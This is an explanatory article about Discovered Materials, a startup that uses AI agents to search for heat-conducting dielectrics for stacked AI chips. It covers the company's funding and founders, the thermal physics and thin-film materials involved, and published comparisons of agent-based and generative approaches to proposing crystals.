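# Discovered Materials, a startup using AI agents to find heat-conducting materials for chips

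## The company, the funding round and the material it wants

Discovered Materials is a San Francisco startup that uses AI to look for new materials for computer chips. Its software proposes materials, simulations test them, and people try to make the best ones in a laboratory. Akash Ramdas, a materials scientist, and Advaith Sridhar, an AI engineer, founded the company in 2026. They are looking first for an electrical insulator that carries heat well. Chipmakers would need such a material to stack memory and processors without overheating them.

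On 10 August 2026 the company announced in a press release that it had raised $9 million in a seed round led by Lightspeed India Partners, the Indian arm of the venture capital firm Lightspeed (Discovered Materials, 2026). Y Combinator, an American accelerator that invests in very young companies and coaches them in batches, also took part, as did Peak XV Partners, which was the Indian and South-East Asian business of Sequoia Capital until 2023. The release also lists three angel investors (individuals who invest their own money): Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator; Gokul Rajaram, a former product executive at Google and Facebook; and Thariq Shihipar, an engineer who has worked on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

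### What the money is for

A seed round is usually the first substantial sum that a company raises from outside investors, who receive shares, or a right to shares later, in return. Most companies at this stage have little or no revenue, so investors are betting largely on the founders and the size of the problem. The lead investor normally negotiates the terms for the others. Discovered Materials did not disclose its valuation or the amount each investor put in. Later reports, including Evertiq's *US startup Discovered Materials closes $9 million seed round* (2026), took their figures from the company's announcement, so the company is the only source for the terms.

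The company intends to spend the money on more staff, a larger laboratory and more capacity for its AI research agents. It has not published how much will go to each.

Discovered Materials says that moving a new material from a science experiment into a fab, or chip factory, takes years and hundreds of millions of dollars. Its $9 million round is less than a twentieth of even $200 million. The money can therefore pay for searching, laboratory trials and evidence that might interest a larger firm. To bring a material into mass production, the company will need partners or much more capital.

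The company and its backers promise faster research, but their figures differ. On its first website the startup, then called matforge, said that finding a new material took more than ten years of laboratory work and that it aimed to find "10x better" alternatives within months. In its August release, the company says its agents compress months of research into days. In the same release, Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at Lightspeed, credits the founders with the ability to compress years of research and development into days. None of these figures is a measurement, and they do not all cover the same work. A computer search may well shrink from months to days while later work, such as growing a material on a wafer and persuading a chipmaker to trust it, takes as long as before.

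### From Matforge to Discovered Materials

The company went through Y Combinator's Spring 2026 batch under the name Matforge. An early directory entry describes a team of two in San Francisco building "AI scientists" for the semiconductor industry and lists Aaron Epstein as the partner responsible for them. The founders had changed the name by the time of the August announcement. A September directory from Y Combinator (2026) has almost the same description under the name Discovered Materials, so the business had not changed. It still lists two employees, although such entries are often out of date.

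The startup has since offered up to $1 million of its own money in prizes for solutions to five long-standing problems in materials science, according to Hindustan Times' *IIT Madras alumni-founded AI startup offers up to $1 million* (2026), published on 8 November. The full amount would equal a ninth of the seed round.

### The founders

Ramdas and Sridhar met more than a decade ago at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, an engineering university in Chennai, and then pursued different training.

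Ramdas earned a master's degree and a doctorate in materials science and engineering at Stanford University and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher. The company says he has spent eleven years researching new materials for chips. His best-known work is on interconnects, the tiny metal wires that connect the transistors on a chip. According to the company, this work was Stanford Engineering's most popular story of 2025.

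In its Y Combinator entry, the company goes further and says that Intel and TSMC, two of the world's largest chip manufacturers, have adopted materials that its founder Ramdas discovered into their roadmaps. A roadmap is a manufacturer's plan of the technologies it expects to develop for future generations of chips. Manufacturers drop or replace many of these options along the way, so a material on a roadmap may never be used in a product. The company repeated the statement in the September directory but left it out of the August press release.

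That research also differs from the present search, because interconnects have to conduct electricity and the company now wants a material that blocks it. Experience with extremely thin layers and with the demands that chipmakers place on anything new still applies.

Sridhar is the chief executive (EconoTimes, *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August*, 2026). He has a master's degree in artificial intelligence from Carnegie Mellon University. He was the founding applied scientist at Persona AI, where he built agents that worked on long tasks for telecommunications and cryptocurrency companies. Luma Labs, which develops video-generating models, later bought Persona AI, and Sridhar worked there as a research engineer. The matforge website lists his specialities as training models further after their initial training, evaluating them, and building the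 software that turns them into agents. Evaluation and agent software make up much of the startup's current work.

### An insulator that moves heat

The company's first target is an electrical insulator meant to conduct heat. Short news reports have described the goal as "heat-tolerant" materials, which suggests instead a semiconductor that keeps working when it is hot.

The company's early wording may have encouraged the misunderstanding. In its Y Combinator entry, the company promised to discover "semiconductor materials", and both founders wrote there that they were "discovering the next silicon". Silicon is a semiconductor, which means engineers can control how well it conducts electricity, and transistors depend on that property. In the industry, however, "semiconductor materials" can mean anything that goes into making a chip, including metals, insulators and glues. Entrepreneur India's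 *Discovered Materials Raises USD9 Mn Seed Round* (2026) more accurately described materials for "thermal dissipation", or removing heat.

A material can tolerate heat without conducting it well. Fused silica, a very pure glass, survives temperatures above 1,000 °C but conducts heat poorly. A layer of it on a hot circuit would be undamaged, but it would trap heat and make the transistors underneath hotter. A material that conducts heat well would carry the heat away and keep the transistors cooler.

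Engineers measure this ability as thermal conductivity (k), in watts per metre per kelvin. It is the heat, in watts, that would flow through a one-metre cube if one face were one degree warmer than the opposite face. Window glass has a thermal conductivity of about 1, and copper about 400.

Copper would carry the heat away, but it would also short-circuit the wiring. The layers between the wires of a chip have to be dielectrics, which are electrical insulators used inside or between chips. The company therefore wants two properties together that seldom occur in the same substance. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, the company's test of how well leading AI models find new chip materials, puts the demand into numbers:

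- The thermal conductivity must exceed 20 watts per metre per kelvin.
- The dielectric constant must stay below 10. This number describes how strongly a material responds to an electric field, and a low value helps to keep signals in neighbouring wires from disturbing one another.
- The material must reach a minimum stiffness.
- The crystal must be dynamically stable, which means that its atoms return to their places after a small disturbance.

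A maximum working temperature does not appear among these criteria, as one would expect it to if heat tolerance were the aim.

The material must also work as a thin film, because chipmakers build chips by depositing layers on a surface such as a silicon wafer. These layers range from less than a nanometre to a few micrometres thick. A substance that forms only as a lump in a furnace is of little use to the company, however well it conducts heat.

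The company has also worked on thermal interface materials, which are layers placed between a chip and its cooler, or between two parts of a package, to help heat cross the joint. In the August release Ramdas said that within three months the company had made "new thermal materials" that match products on which the largest chemical companies spent years. EconoTimes identifies these as thermal interface materials, made and tested during the Y Combinator programme, and adds that the company has not linked them to the candidates from its benchmark. If the result holds, it is evidence of the founders' skill in the laboratory, but only weak evidence that they can make the insulator, because a layer at a joint does not have to meet the same demands as a film among the wires of a chip.

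### Agents, harnesses and candidates

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using software tools and reading their results. Asked for an insulator that conducts heat, an ordinary chatbot can name substances from its training data, while an agent can propose a crystal that wasn't in that data and simulate it to predict its conductivity. The agent can then swap one element for another and run the simulation again, and may repeat this for hours.

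To do this, the model needs a harness, which is the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. In materials research, the harness connects the model to simulation programs, records what it has tried, and defines which results count. A poor harness can spoil a good model's work, for example by letting it submit a guessed value when the task requires a calculated one.

The seven models in Discovered Materials' benchmark come from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, Anthropic's Claude and Moonshot's Kimi, and any competitor can rent them. The company itself contributes the harness, the simulations, the graders that check the results, and the laboratory. It says it will keep building graders for both simulation and experiment.

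A candidate is a proposed material, given as a chemical composition and an arrangement of atoms, that has not yet been made. The company's announcements tend to describe its candidates as "discovered". Its release refers to "hundreds of new materials discovered by frontier AI models", and its benchmark page puts the number above 500. These are candidates that have passed a set of calculations. According to EconoTimes, the benchmark counted a material as new if it had no record of being deposited as a thin film under the specified manufacturing conditions, so chemists may already know some of the compositions in other forms.

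### The route from idea to product

An agent proposes a candidate crystal, and simulations predict whether it would hold together and how it would respond to heat and electric fields. If the candidate passes, the agent writes a synthesis recipe listing the ingredients, equipment, temperatures and steps. People in a laboratory try to follow the recipe, then test whether they have made the intended material and whether it conducts heat as well as the simulations predicted. If it does, the company can license the material, or the method of making it, to a manufacturer.

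Of the more than 500 candidates for the insulator in the benchmark, only one came with a recipe plausible enough to attempt, as graded by a language model using criteria written by experts. The company has begun trying to make that material. According to EconoTimes, as of 20 October 2026 it had reported no success and given no date for its next milestone.

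## Why AI chips need electrical insulators that carry heat

A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. That heat has to cross several solid layers before it reaches a coolant, and each layer makes the transistors behind it a little hotter. In most of today's AI processors, the main path for heat bypasses the dielectrics, which are the chip's electrical insulators. If chipmakers stack memory and processors on top of one another, heat will have to pass through the dielectrics, and the usual ones conduct it about as poorly as window glass.

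### From the transistor to the coolant

Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the world's AI computing. A GPU contains one or more dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. The transistors sit on one face of the die, under layers of copper wiring and dielectric. Manufacturers usually mount the die with that face down, so its bare silicon back points towards the cooler.

Heat from a transistor first moves up through the silicon, which conducts heat well. It then passes through a thermal interface material into a metal lid, which spreads it sideways, and through a second interface material into a copper cold plate, where flowing liquid carries it away. A small share flows down into the circuit board instead, as *Beyond Conventional Cooling* describes.

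The interface materials are necessary because two solid surfaces touch only at their high points, and the air in the gaps between them hardly conducts heat. Grease, soft polymers, graphene sheets or liquid metal can fill those gaps. Many of these layers can safely conduct electricity because they lie outside the circuit.

The temperature of a chip's transistors equals the temperature of the incoming coolant plus the power times the total thermal resistance. Tom's Hardware's *Frore claims its LiquidJet can drop Nvidia Rubin GPU temperatures by 10°C* applies this equation to Rubin, Nvidia's data-centre GPU for 2026. The coolant may enter at up to 45 °C, and Frore Systems, which makes cold plates, assumes that the silicon must stay below 95 °C. With coolant at 45 °C, the temperature can rise by only 50 °C across all the layers together. In Frore's model, removing the lid and the graphene layer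 beneath it would cool the transistors by as much as 20 °C. This is a calculation by a company that sells coolers, but it gives an idea of how much of the 50 °C the lid and the layer beneath it can use up.

Even in single chips, heat escapes less easily through the silicon in some new designs. These designs deliver power from the back of the die, which requires manufacturers to thin the silicon to a micrometre or less and bond it to a carrier wafer with a layer of oxide. *Thermal management materials for 3D-stacked integrated circuits* (Woon, Kasperovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at TSMC, Stanford and the University of Tokyo, estimates that this raises self-heating in the transistors by about 30 percent.

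### What each layer costs

Heat flux is the heat that crosses a unit of area each second. Discovered Materials puts it at roughly 140 watts per square centimetre for current GPUs, and Pulse 2.0's *Discovered Materials Raises $9 Million Seed Funding To Accelerate AI-Powered Semiconductor Materials* repeats the figure. That is high for most GPUs now in use. *Multi-Objective Optimization and Performance Evaluation of Rhombic Pin-Fin Microchannel Heat Sinks* gives 80 to 100 watts per square centimetre for Nvidia's older H100, which draws up to 700 watts.

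Rubin comes closer to the company's number. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives its power as 2,300 watts, up from an earlier 1,800. Rubin has two dies, each close to 8.6 square centimetres, the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. Dividing the power by their combined area gives 134 watts per square centimetre, or 105 at the earlier rating. The true average is somewhat lower because the memory beside the dies uses part of the power. The company's number is therefore reasonable as an average over the die for the newest and hottest GPUs, though small hot spots exceed it.

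The temperature drop across a flat layer follows from the heat flux, the thickness of the layer (t) and its thermal conductivity (k):

ΔT = q · t / k

At 140 watts per square centimetre, which is 1.4 million watts per square metre, typical layers give these results:

| Layer | Thickness | k (W/m·K) | Temperature drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon dioxide | 1 µm | 1.4 | 1 K |
| Silicon die | 775 µm | about 120 when warm | 9 K |
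| Ordinary interface material | 50 µm | 5 | 14 K |
| Better interface material | 50 µm | 20 | 3.5 K |
| Copper plate | 2 mm | 400 | 7 K |

One micrometre of silicon dioxide, the standard dielectric, resists heat flow as much as 86 micrometres of silicon. The interface layer accounts for the largest share of the temperature rise, and a better one would save 10.5 K, a fifth of the 50 K allowance. The k of 5 assumed for the existing layer is realistic, since Patsnap, which sells patent data, gives 3 to 6 for conventional polymer-based materials. Thermal interface materials are attractive to a young company because they can improve chips that already exist, whereas a better dielectric between the wires would do little for a die that loses its heat through its back.

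### Why chipmakers want to stack memory on processors

A language model generates one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and for each token the processor has to fetch a large part of the model from memory. In *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) identify these fetches, not the arithmetic, as the main bottleneck in generating tokens.

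Today's GPUs keep their fastest memory in stacks of chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sit beside the processor. Data travels sideways between them through wires, and sending a bit means charging or discharging a wire. A longer wire has more capacitance, so this takes more energy. The stacks also take up space along the GPU's edge, which is limited. Chen, Lofrano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond HBM-on-GPU* that links to other GPUs could use that space.

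With 3D stacking, the memory sits on top of the processor. Manufacturers can join the two by hybrid bonding, which fuses copper pads on one die directly to those on the other. *M3D-FLOW* (2026) describes up to 110,000 such connections per square millimetre. Li and colleagues put the energy needed to access memory through these connections at 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules per bit, 77 to 83 percent less than with HBM.

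Hybrid bonding would save a lot of power in Rubin, which has a reported memory bandwidth of 22.2 terabytes, or about 180 trillion bits, per second. At the roughly 3.8 picojoules per bit which that comparison implies for HBM, moving data at full speed would take around 680 watts. Hybrid bonding would cut this to between 120 and 160 watts. Rubin's newer memory probably wastes less energy than the HBM in the comparison, so the real saving would be smaller. Still, stacking reduces the heat a computer produces for the same work. That is half of the company's case for it, and the other half is that the remaining heat has to be removed.

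### How a stack traps heat

Stacking puts more heat under each square centimetre of cooler and places some of the heat sources further from it. If four stacked tiers each emit 35 watts per square centimetre upwards, the total is again 140 watts per square centimetre. If there are also 10 micrometres of silicon dioxide above every tier, the bottom oxide layer carries the heat of one tier, the next carries the heat of two, and the top layer carries the heat of all four.

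| Oxide layer | Heat flux (W/cm²) | Drop with k = 1.4 | Drop with k = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above tier 1 (bottom) | 35 | 2.5 K | 0.25 K |
| Above tier 2 | 70 | 5 K | 0.5 K |
| Above tier 3 | 105 | 7.5 K | 0.75 K |
| Above tier 4 (top) | 140 | 10 K | 1 K |
| Total | | 25 K | 2.5 K |

The oxide alone would use half of the 50 K allowance. A dielectric that conducts heat ten times better would cut that from 25 K to 2.5 K.

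The total temperature drop across the oxide grows in proportion to n(n + 1)/2, where n is the number of tiers, so eight such tiers would have a drop of 90 K. The total also depends on which tiers emit the heat. If a GPU at the bottom emitted all 140 watts and the memory above it none, the temperature would drop by 10 K across each of the four oxide layers, or 40 K altogether.

These calculations assume that heat flows straight up, with no hot spots. They leave out the silicon, the resistance at the boundaries between materials, and the copper connections, which carry some heat through the oxide. They also treat the many layers of wiring and glue in each tier as ten micrometres of solid oxide. For the bond between memory and processor, Chen and colleagues assume 13 micrometres of material with a k of 3.6, which has half the thermal resistance of that oxide. But the porous dielectrics between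 the finest wires conduct heat less well than silicon dioxide.

Fuller simulations predict worse heating. Researchers at imec, a Belgian centre for chip research, modelled a GPU with memory towers beside it and then with the towers on top. The peak temperature rose from 69.1 °C to 141.7 °C under the same cooling, according to TechRadar's *HBM-on-GPU set to power the next revolution in AI accelerators*. This is a particular problem for memory, which tolerates less heat than a processor. Dynamic memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a small charge that leaks away faster when hot, so a hot chip has to rewrite its contents more often. *Tri-Stack-PIM* (2026), a design for a stacked AI processor, sets the limit for reliable operation at 85 °C.

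Imec got its stack down to 70.8 °C without a new dielectric. It removed a layer of each memory tower, merged others, cooled the package from both sides and halved the GPU's clock rate, which TechRadar reports slowed the training of AI models. A better dielectric would have to compete with such measures or, more likely, would let designers skip some of them.

In their 2026 study, Chen and colleagues, also at imec, start from an improved stack that peaks at 121.7 °C. They turn the memory dies on edge and place solid slabs between them to carry heat upwards. With slabs 5 millimetres high, the peak is 100.2 °C for copper and 86.9 °C for diamond. Diamond keeps the peak 13 °C lower than copper does, but still leaves the stack just above the 85 °C limit. These slabs are far thicker than any film between wires, so the result supports the general idea more than the company's particular target.

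*A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (Barua, Udoy and Aziz, 2026) cites more direct evidence from Köroğlu and Pop, who found that replacing the usual dielectrics with insulators of higher thermal conductivity noticeably reduces the resistance to heat spreading in stacks of logic chips.

### Why few insulators conduct heat well

In a metal, the free electrons that carry current also carry most of the heat, so good electrical conductors tend to conduct heat well. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA-Led Team Discovers Metallic Material with Record Thermal Conductivity* (2026) describes a form of tantalum nitride that conducts heat nearly three times as well as copper, a record for a metallic material. Like copper, it also conducts electricity, so it couldn't insulate a chip's wires from each other.

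An insulator has almost no free electrons. Its heat travels as phonons, the quanta of atomic vibration, and a simple formula gives its conductivity:

k ≈ (1/3) · C · v · Λ

C is the heat capacity per unit of volume, or how much heat a cubic metre takes up for each degree it warms. The speed of the phonons is v, and Λ is their mean free path, the average distance a phonon travels before something scatters it. The factor of one third is there because phonons move in three dimensions and heat flow is measured along only one.

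Diamond conducts heat better than silicon dioxide mainly because its phonons have a longer mean free path. The two materials' heat capacities are nearly equal, at about 1.8 and 1.6 million joules per cubic metre per kelvin. Phonons move roughly three times faster in diamond, at some 13,000 metres per second against 4,000, because its atoms are light and its bonds stiff. With a k of 2,200 for diamond and 1.4 for silicon dioxide, the formula gives mean free paths of about 280 nanometres and 0.7 nanometres, a difference of some 400 times. Phonons travel far through diamond's regular crystal before scattering. The silicon dioxide in chips is a glass, in which the atoms have no regular order, so phonons scatter after passing a few atoms.

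Good heat-conducting insulators need light atoms, stiff bonds and a simple, nearly perfect crystal, and few materials have all three. The need for a low dielectric constant makes the search harder. Chipmakers have usually lowered the constant by making insulators more open or porous, but pores block the atomic vibrations that carry heat.

Small crystal grains in a film can also shorten a long mean free path, because phonons scatter where the grains meet. A rough estimate of the new path is 1/Λ(film) = 1/Λ(bulk) + 1/L, where L is the grain size. For diamond with 4-nanometre grains, this gives a k of about 31. *High Thermal Conductivity of Back-End-of-Line Compatible Diamond Films* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Angadi and colleagues of no more than about 12 in diamond with grains of 3 to 5 nanometres. The estimate is too high because it leaves out the disordered carbon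 and other defects that gather between the grains. The surfaces of a thin film also scatter phonons. Silicon can lose half its conductivity in films thinner than 100 nanometres, according to Woon and colleagues. A k computed for a perfect crystal is therefore closer to an upper limit for the film than to a prediction.

### The films that exist today

The three leading insulators are aluminium nitride, boron nitride and diamond. Woon and colleagues collected most of the large-crystal values below. The film values are for layers made at about 400 °C or less, a temperature finished wiring can survive.

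| Material | k, large crystal (W/m·K) | k, low-temperature film (W/m·K) | Dielectric constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon dioxide (glass) | 1.4 | about 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Aluminium nitride | about 300 | about 45 to 100 | about 9 |
| Hexagonal boron nitride | 220 to 420 along its sheets, under 5 across them | similar to silicon dioxide when the sheets stand upright | about 4 to 7, depending on direction |
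| Diamond | 1,700 to 2,400 | about 73 to 300 | 5.7 |

Aluminium nitride is currently the most practical of the three. In *High Thermal Conductivity in Back-End-of-Line Compatible AlN Thin Films*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) deposited films 600 and 1,200 nanometres thick at 400 °C on four different surfaces and measured a thermal conductivity above 45 on all of them. In their simulation of a single transistor, covering it with 600 nanometres of the material lowered its peak temperature from 92.3 °C to 51.7 °C. Covering only the transistor's channel lowered the temperature by less than half as much, because the heat had less area to spread over. A film can therefore help by moving heat sideways, away from a hot spot, as well as upwards.

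Boron nitride consists of flat sheets, and heat moves easily along them but hardly from one to the next. In a film that lies flat, heat must cross the sheets to reach the cooler. Most studies have also used flakes peeled from crystals grown at high temperature, a method that does not suit factory production.

Reported k values for diamond films vary widely. Liu and colleagues grew films below 400 °C and measured a k of 73 at a thickness of 760 nanometres and 86 at 1,000. Malakoutian and colleagues had earlier reported about 300 for a film of nearly 800 nanometres grown at 400 °C. The measurement method may explain part of the gap. Liu's team measured from the side where growth began, where the grains are smallest, by heating a metal coating on the film with laser pulses and tracking how it cooled. In older films grown at 750 °C, Sood and colleagues had found 89 from that side and 210 in another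 measurement. Very thin films are also hard to measure if they conduct heat well, because they add so little resistance that the instrument can barely detect it. Guo and colleagues note that some published values for aluminium nitride films thinner than 300 nanometres exceed the theoretical maximum. A single high value for a new thin film therefore deserves some suspicion.

Even the lower values matter for Discovered Materials. The company asks for a k above 20 and a dielectric constant below 10, and aluminium nitride films made at a suitable temperature already meet both requirements. A new material will need some other advantage, such as a lower dielectric constant or a simpler process. Woon and colleagues, reviewers from the largest contract chipmaker, think the main difficulty is getting known materials into production, not finding new ones. Their affiliation gives this view some weight,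 and it is the best argument against starting with a search for new crystals.

### What else a film must satisfy

A high k is only one item on a chipmaker's list, and the items often conflict.

- The film must form at about 400 °C or below if transistors and wiring are already in place. Diamond normally grows at 650 to 1,000 °C, and cooler growth tends to leave more defects, which lower k.
- It must expand with heat at nearly the same rate as its neighbours. Copper expands about six times as much as silicon, and diamond less than half as much. A poor match bends the wafer or cracks the film as it cools.
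- It must block current at the chip's working voltage, even when very thin. Its dielectric constant should also be low, because a higher one slows signals and makes each of them cost more energy. Replacing silicon dioxide with aluminium nitride would more than double the capacitance between two wires.
- It must stick to the layers around it and come out flat enough for the next step. Liu's team deliberately lifted its diamond films off the silicon with adhesive tape, because their upper surface was too rough to measure. In a chip, a film has to stay in place through polishing and repeated heating. Diamond is also so hard that polishing removes less than 10 milligrams an hour.
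- It must pass heat on to its neighbours. Phonons do not cross easily between materials that vibrate differently, so the temperature jumps at each boundary.

Thermal resistance at the boundaries between materials limits what a higher k can achieve. Guo and colleagues take 100 megawatts per square metre per kelvin as the typical thermal conductance of a boundary between two dielectrics, which makes one boundary as resistive as 14 nanometres of silicon dioxide. At a heat flux of 140 watts per square centimetre, 600 nanometres of silicon dioxide adds 0.6 K. The same thickness of aluminium nitride with a k of 70 adds about 0.04 K including its two boundaries, which account for 70 percent of that. Raising k from 70 to 1,000 would remove less than a third of the 0.04 K. When heat flows straight through a film this thin, almost all the benefit comes from replacing silicon dioxide with a material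 like aluminium nitride. A much higher k helps mainly in thicker layers and in spreading heat sideways from a hot spot.

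## How the agents propose materials

A search at Discovered Materials begins when Ramdas gives the agents a research direction, within which they look for particular crystals. The agents use Anthropic's language models, which run in a harness the founders built, according to Fernholz's TechCrunch article *Discovered Materials is playing AI whack-a-mole to hunt cooler chips*. The company could change its supplier, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found more materials per run in the company's benchmark than any of Anthropic's models.

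### A single search run

To propose a candidate, an agent has to specify its chemical formula, the size and shape of its unit cell (the small block that repeats to build up the crystal), and the position of every atom in that cell. The formula alone isn't enough because the same atoms can form very different solids. Carbon, for example, can form diamond, which is an electrical insulator, or graphite, which conducts electricity.

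The agent then tests the crystal in simulations that use physics models the founders trained, Fernholz reports. If the predicted conductivity is too low, the agent might swap a heavy element for a lighter one, rearrange the same atoms or abandon that family of compounds.

A run lasts about eight hours. In an online discussion of the benchmark, the founders explained that a model can generate each candidate quickly but needs the eight hours to go back and forth with its tools until it has something worth submitting. Discovered Materials says its benchmark runs are 30 million to 100 million tokens long, or roughly 1,000 to 3,500 tokens a second over eight hours. That is faster than one model normally writes, so much of the total is probably earlier text that the model rereads at each step.

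The company has published a fragment of one benchmark run, in which Claude Fable 5 was working through the diamanes, very thin sheets of diamond with hydrogen on both faces. In the model's results, the two-layer version had a thermal conductivity of 684 watts per metre per kelvin and a dielectric constant of 4.47. For four layers the values were 658 and 5.01, still far inside the limits. The model therefore planned to continue to C₈H, which has eight layers, and wrote that each new composition would add another candidate with a good score and could reuse the same recipe. This lengthens the list of candidates efficiently but is a poor way to explore chemistry, because a chipmaker who cannot deposit four layers of diamane could not use an eight-layer version either.

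The benchmark search covers only crystals. The founders left out glasses and most polymers because, with few exceptions, these conduct less than 2 or 3 watts per metre per kelvin. But they also say people in the industry keep telling them that crystalline films are a "pipe dream" and that most materials in real chips will be amorphous, like glass. If those people are right, many of the materials the agents propose will lose most of their conductivity when made into amorphous films for chips.

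### From 20 guesses a day to thousands

Sridhar told Fernholz that Ramdas made "maybe 20 guesses a day" during his doctorate, and that the company now makes thousands a day by running agents on cloud computers around the clock.

An agent's guesses may not be comparable to a doctoral student's, however, because a student rejects many ideas before writing any down, while an agent can simulate poor ones too. The figure measures how many ideas the company can try, and is weak evidence of how many good ones it finds. Mohapatra, whose firm led the seed round, does not think a shortage of candidates is holding the field back. He told Fernholz that the bottleneck is "filtering them correctly and synthesizing them".

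### What "swarm" means

In its Y Combinator entry and on its first website, Matforge's *AI scientists for material discovery*, the startup promises to find materials with "a swarm of AI agents". It has described several agents that run at once on directions from Ramdas. This is a looser use of "swarm" than is common in computer science, where the word often means many simple units that coordinate without a central controller. The company has not disclosed how many agents there are, whether they specialise in different tasks or whether they see one another's results.

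Adding agents helps only if they search different places, which depends partly on how much they share with each other. Ten agents that share nothing may all propose the same crystal, but if they share everything, one early success may draw all ten towards the same family of compounds.

### Other ways to generate candidates

Chemists have long found new crystals by substitution, replacing one element in a known crystal with another of similar size and charge. For example, replacing the gallium in gallium nitride with aluminium gives aluminium nitride, which has the same arrangement of atoms. A pair of elements can also replace a single one. Replacing every two aluminium atoms in aluminium nitride with one magnesium and one silicon gives MgSiN₂. The charges still balance because magnesium's +2 and silicon's +4 add up to the same +6 as two aluminium atoms at +3 each. A short program can make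 thousands of such swaps with little computing power, and the results tend to be plausible because the parent crystal exists. But substitution alone cannot find a new arrangement of atoms.

Generative models can propose new crystals. Microsoft's MatterGen is a diffusion model, a type also used to generate images. During training, a program scrambles known crystals step by step, and the model learns to reverse the process. To make a new crystal, it starts with a random arrangement and repeatedly adjusts the elements, their positions and the unit cell until it reaches a plausible structure. Researchers can steer it towards a property by training it further on examples labelled with that property, if they have enough of them. A new target may require more training.

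A researcher can give a language model a new target by describing it in a sentence. The model can also draw on the chemistry in its training data, look up papers if the harness allows it, and use both of the other methods as tools. If ten nitrides fail for the same reason, it can switch to another group of compounds, whereas a generative model working alone would keep sampling as before.

A language model's main weaknesses in proposing materials are geometry and originality. It writes atomic positions as text, and nothing in that process prevents it from putting two atoms almost on top of each other, so other software has to check the result. It also tends to repeat crystals from its training data.

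### Guided search against direct generation

*LLEMA* (Abhyankar, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether feedback and chemical rules could overcome these weaknesses. The system gives a language model a written task, numerical limits on the material's properties, and examples of earlier successes and failures. After the first round, it also supplies rules from domain scientists, such as replacing an element with one from the same group of the periodic table. The model outputs a formula, a unit cell and atomic positions.

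Software then looks up the candidate's properties in databases such as the Materials Project, a large public collection of calculated crystal data. If the candidate isn't listed, machine-learning models estimate its properties. Candidates that meet every limit go into a pool of successes, and the rest go into a pool of failures. Later prompts include examples from both pools. The system also keeps five separate populations, or "islands", to develop different lines of search in parallel, which is one published way to address the problem of a swarm's members all converging on one idea.

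A hit was a candidate whose looked-up or predicted properties met all the limits at once. For wide-bandgap semiconductors, there were two:

- The band gap had to be at least 2.5 electronvolts. This is the energy that an electron needs before it can carry current.
- The formation energy had to be −1.0 electronvolt per atom or lower, which means that the elements release at least that much energy when they combine.

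Using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as its language model, LLEMA produced hits with 33.6 percent of its candidates, compared with 6.6 percent for MatterGen. When the researchers also required that hits be predicted to be stable, the figures fell to 22.4 and 4.2 percent.

LLEMA had a higher hit rate than MatterGen in 13 of the 14 tasks. The exception was structural materials for aerospace, where MatterGen scored 7.3 percent and LLEMA 1.0 percent. For insulating dielectrics, the task that sounds closest to the startup's, LLEMA scored 17.6 percent and MatterGen 0.9 percent. But that task required a dielectric constant of at least 8, while Discovered Materials wants one below 10. None of the 14 tasks set a limit on thermal conductivity.

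The researchers let the generative models propose about ten times as many candidates to compensate for their lack of feedback, but this does not make the comparison fairer, because more attempts raise the number of hits but not the hit rate. LLEMA also had the advantage of learning from the same property predictors that later scored it. Some of its hits may therefore come from exploiting errors in those predictors, and only more accurate calculations or lab tests could show how many.

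A second test separated the parts of the system. It combined four tasks, with the limits relaxed by 20 percent:

| Method | Hit rate | Candidates already known |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 4.4% | 95.3% |
| With memory of earlier results | 15.1% | 58.3% |
| With evolutionary search but no chemical rules | 29.8% | 25.3% |
| Full LLEMA | 30.2% | 16.6% |

On its own, the language model, GPT-4o-mini, almost always returned a known material. Memory and evolutionary search accounted for nearly all the gain in hit rate, while the chemical rules mainly made the candidates more novel and more stable. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is much weaker than the models available to Discovered Materials, but the comparison suggests that the harness deserves as much attention as the model.

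### Planning with a limited number of queries

The *LLEMA* comparison used a generative model by itself, but a company would normally generate many crystals, rank them with a fast simulation and examine only the best. *MADE* (Malik, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with that kind of pipeline.

Each method had 50 queries per run. In each query, the method submits one crystal and receives an energy predicted by a machine-learned interatomic potential. This model is trained on quantum calculations and predicts atomic energies and forces far faster than those calculations. The limit imitates real research, where each accurate simulation or laboratory experiment is expensive. The main test covered 30 sets of three, four or five metallic elements, with five runs on each set.

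A proposed crystal counted as a hit if it was new, differed from the method's earlier proposals, and had an energy above hull of no more than 0.1 electronvolts per atom, regardless of its other properties. Energy above hull is how much less stable a crystal is than the most stable competing mix of known phases with the same composition.

The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Before each query, it could take up to ten steps with its tools. It could request structures from Chemeleon, a generative model, or write one itself, then score the candidates with a potential that required less compute and choose one to submit. It saw the results of its 20 most recent queries. Its instructions were not to rule out a whole composition because of one unstable structure, and to balance new compositions against promising old ones.

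| Method | Speed compared with random search | Queries that were hits |
|---|---|---|
| Random compositions and structures | 1.0 | 12% |
| Language model picks compositions, random structures | 1.2 | 12% |
| Chemeleon, random compositions | 1.7 | 19% |
| Language model picks compositions for Chemeleon | 3.9 | 26% |
| Chemeleon, then ranking by a cheaper potential | 6.4 | 39% |
| Agent | 5.4 | 40% |

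Speed here is the number of queries random search needed to make a given number of finds, divided by the number the method needed. The agent, a language model that makes decisions at every step, scored 5.4. The fixed pipeline, an ordinary program that generates 1,024 crystals and sorts them, scored 6.4. Each score has a standard error of 0.5, so the test does not clearly show that either method is faster.

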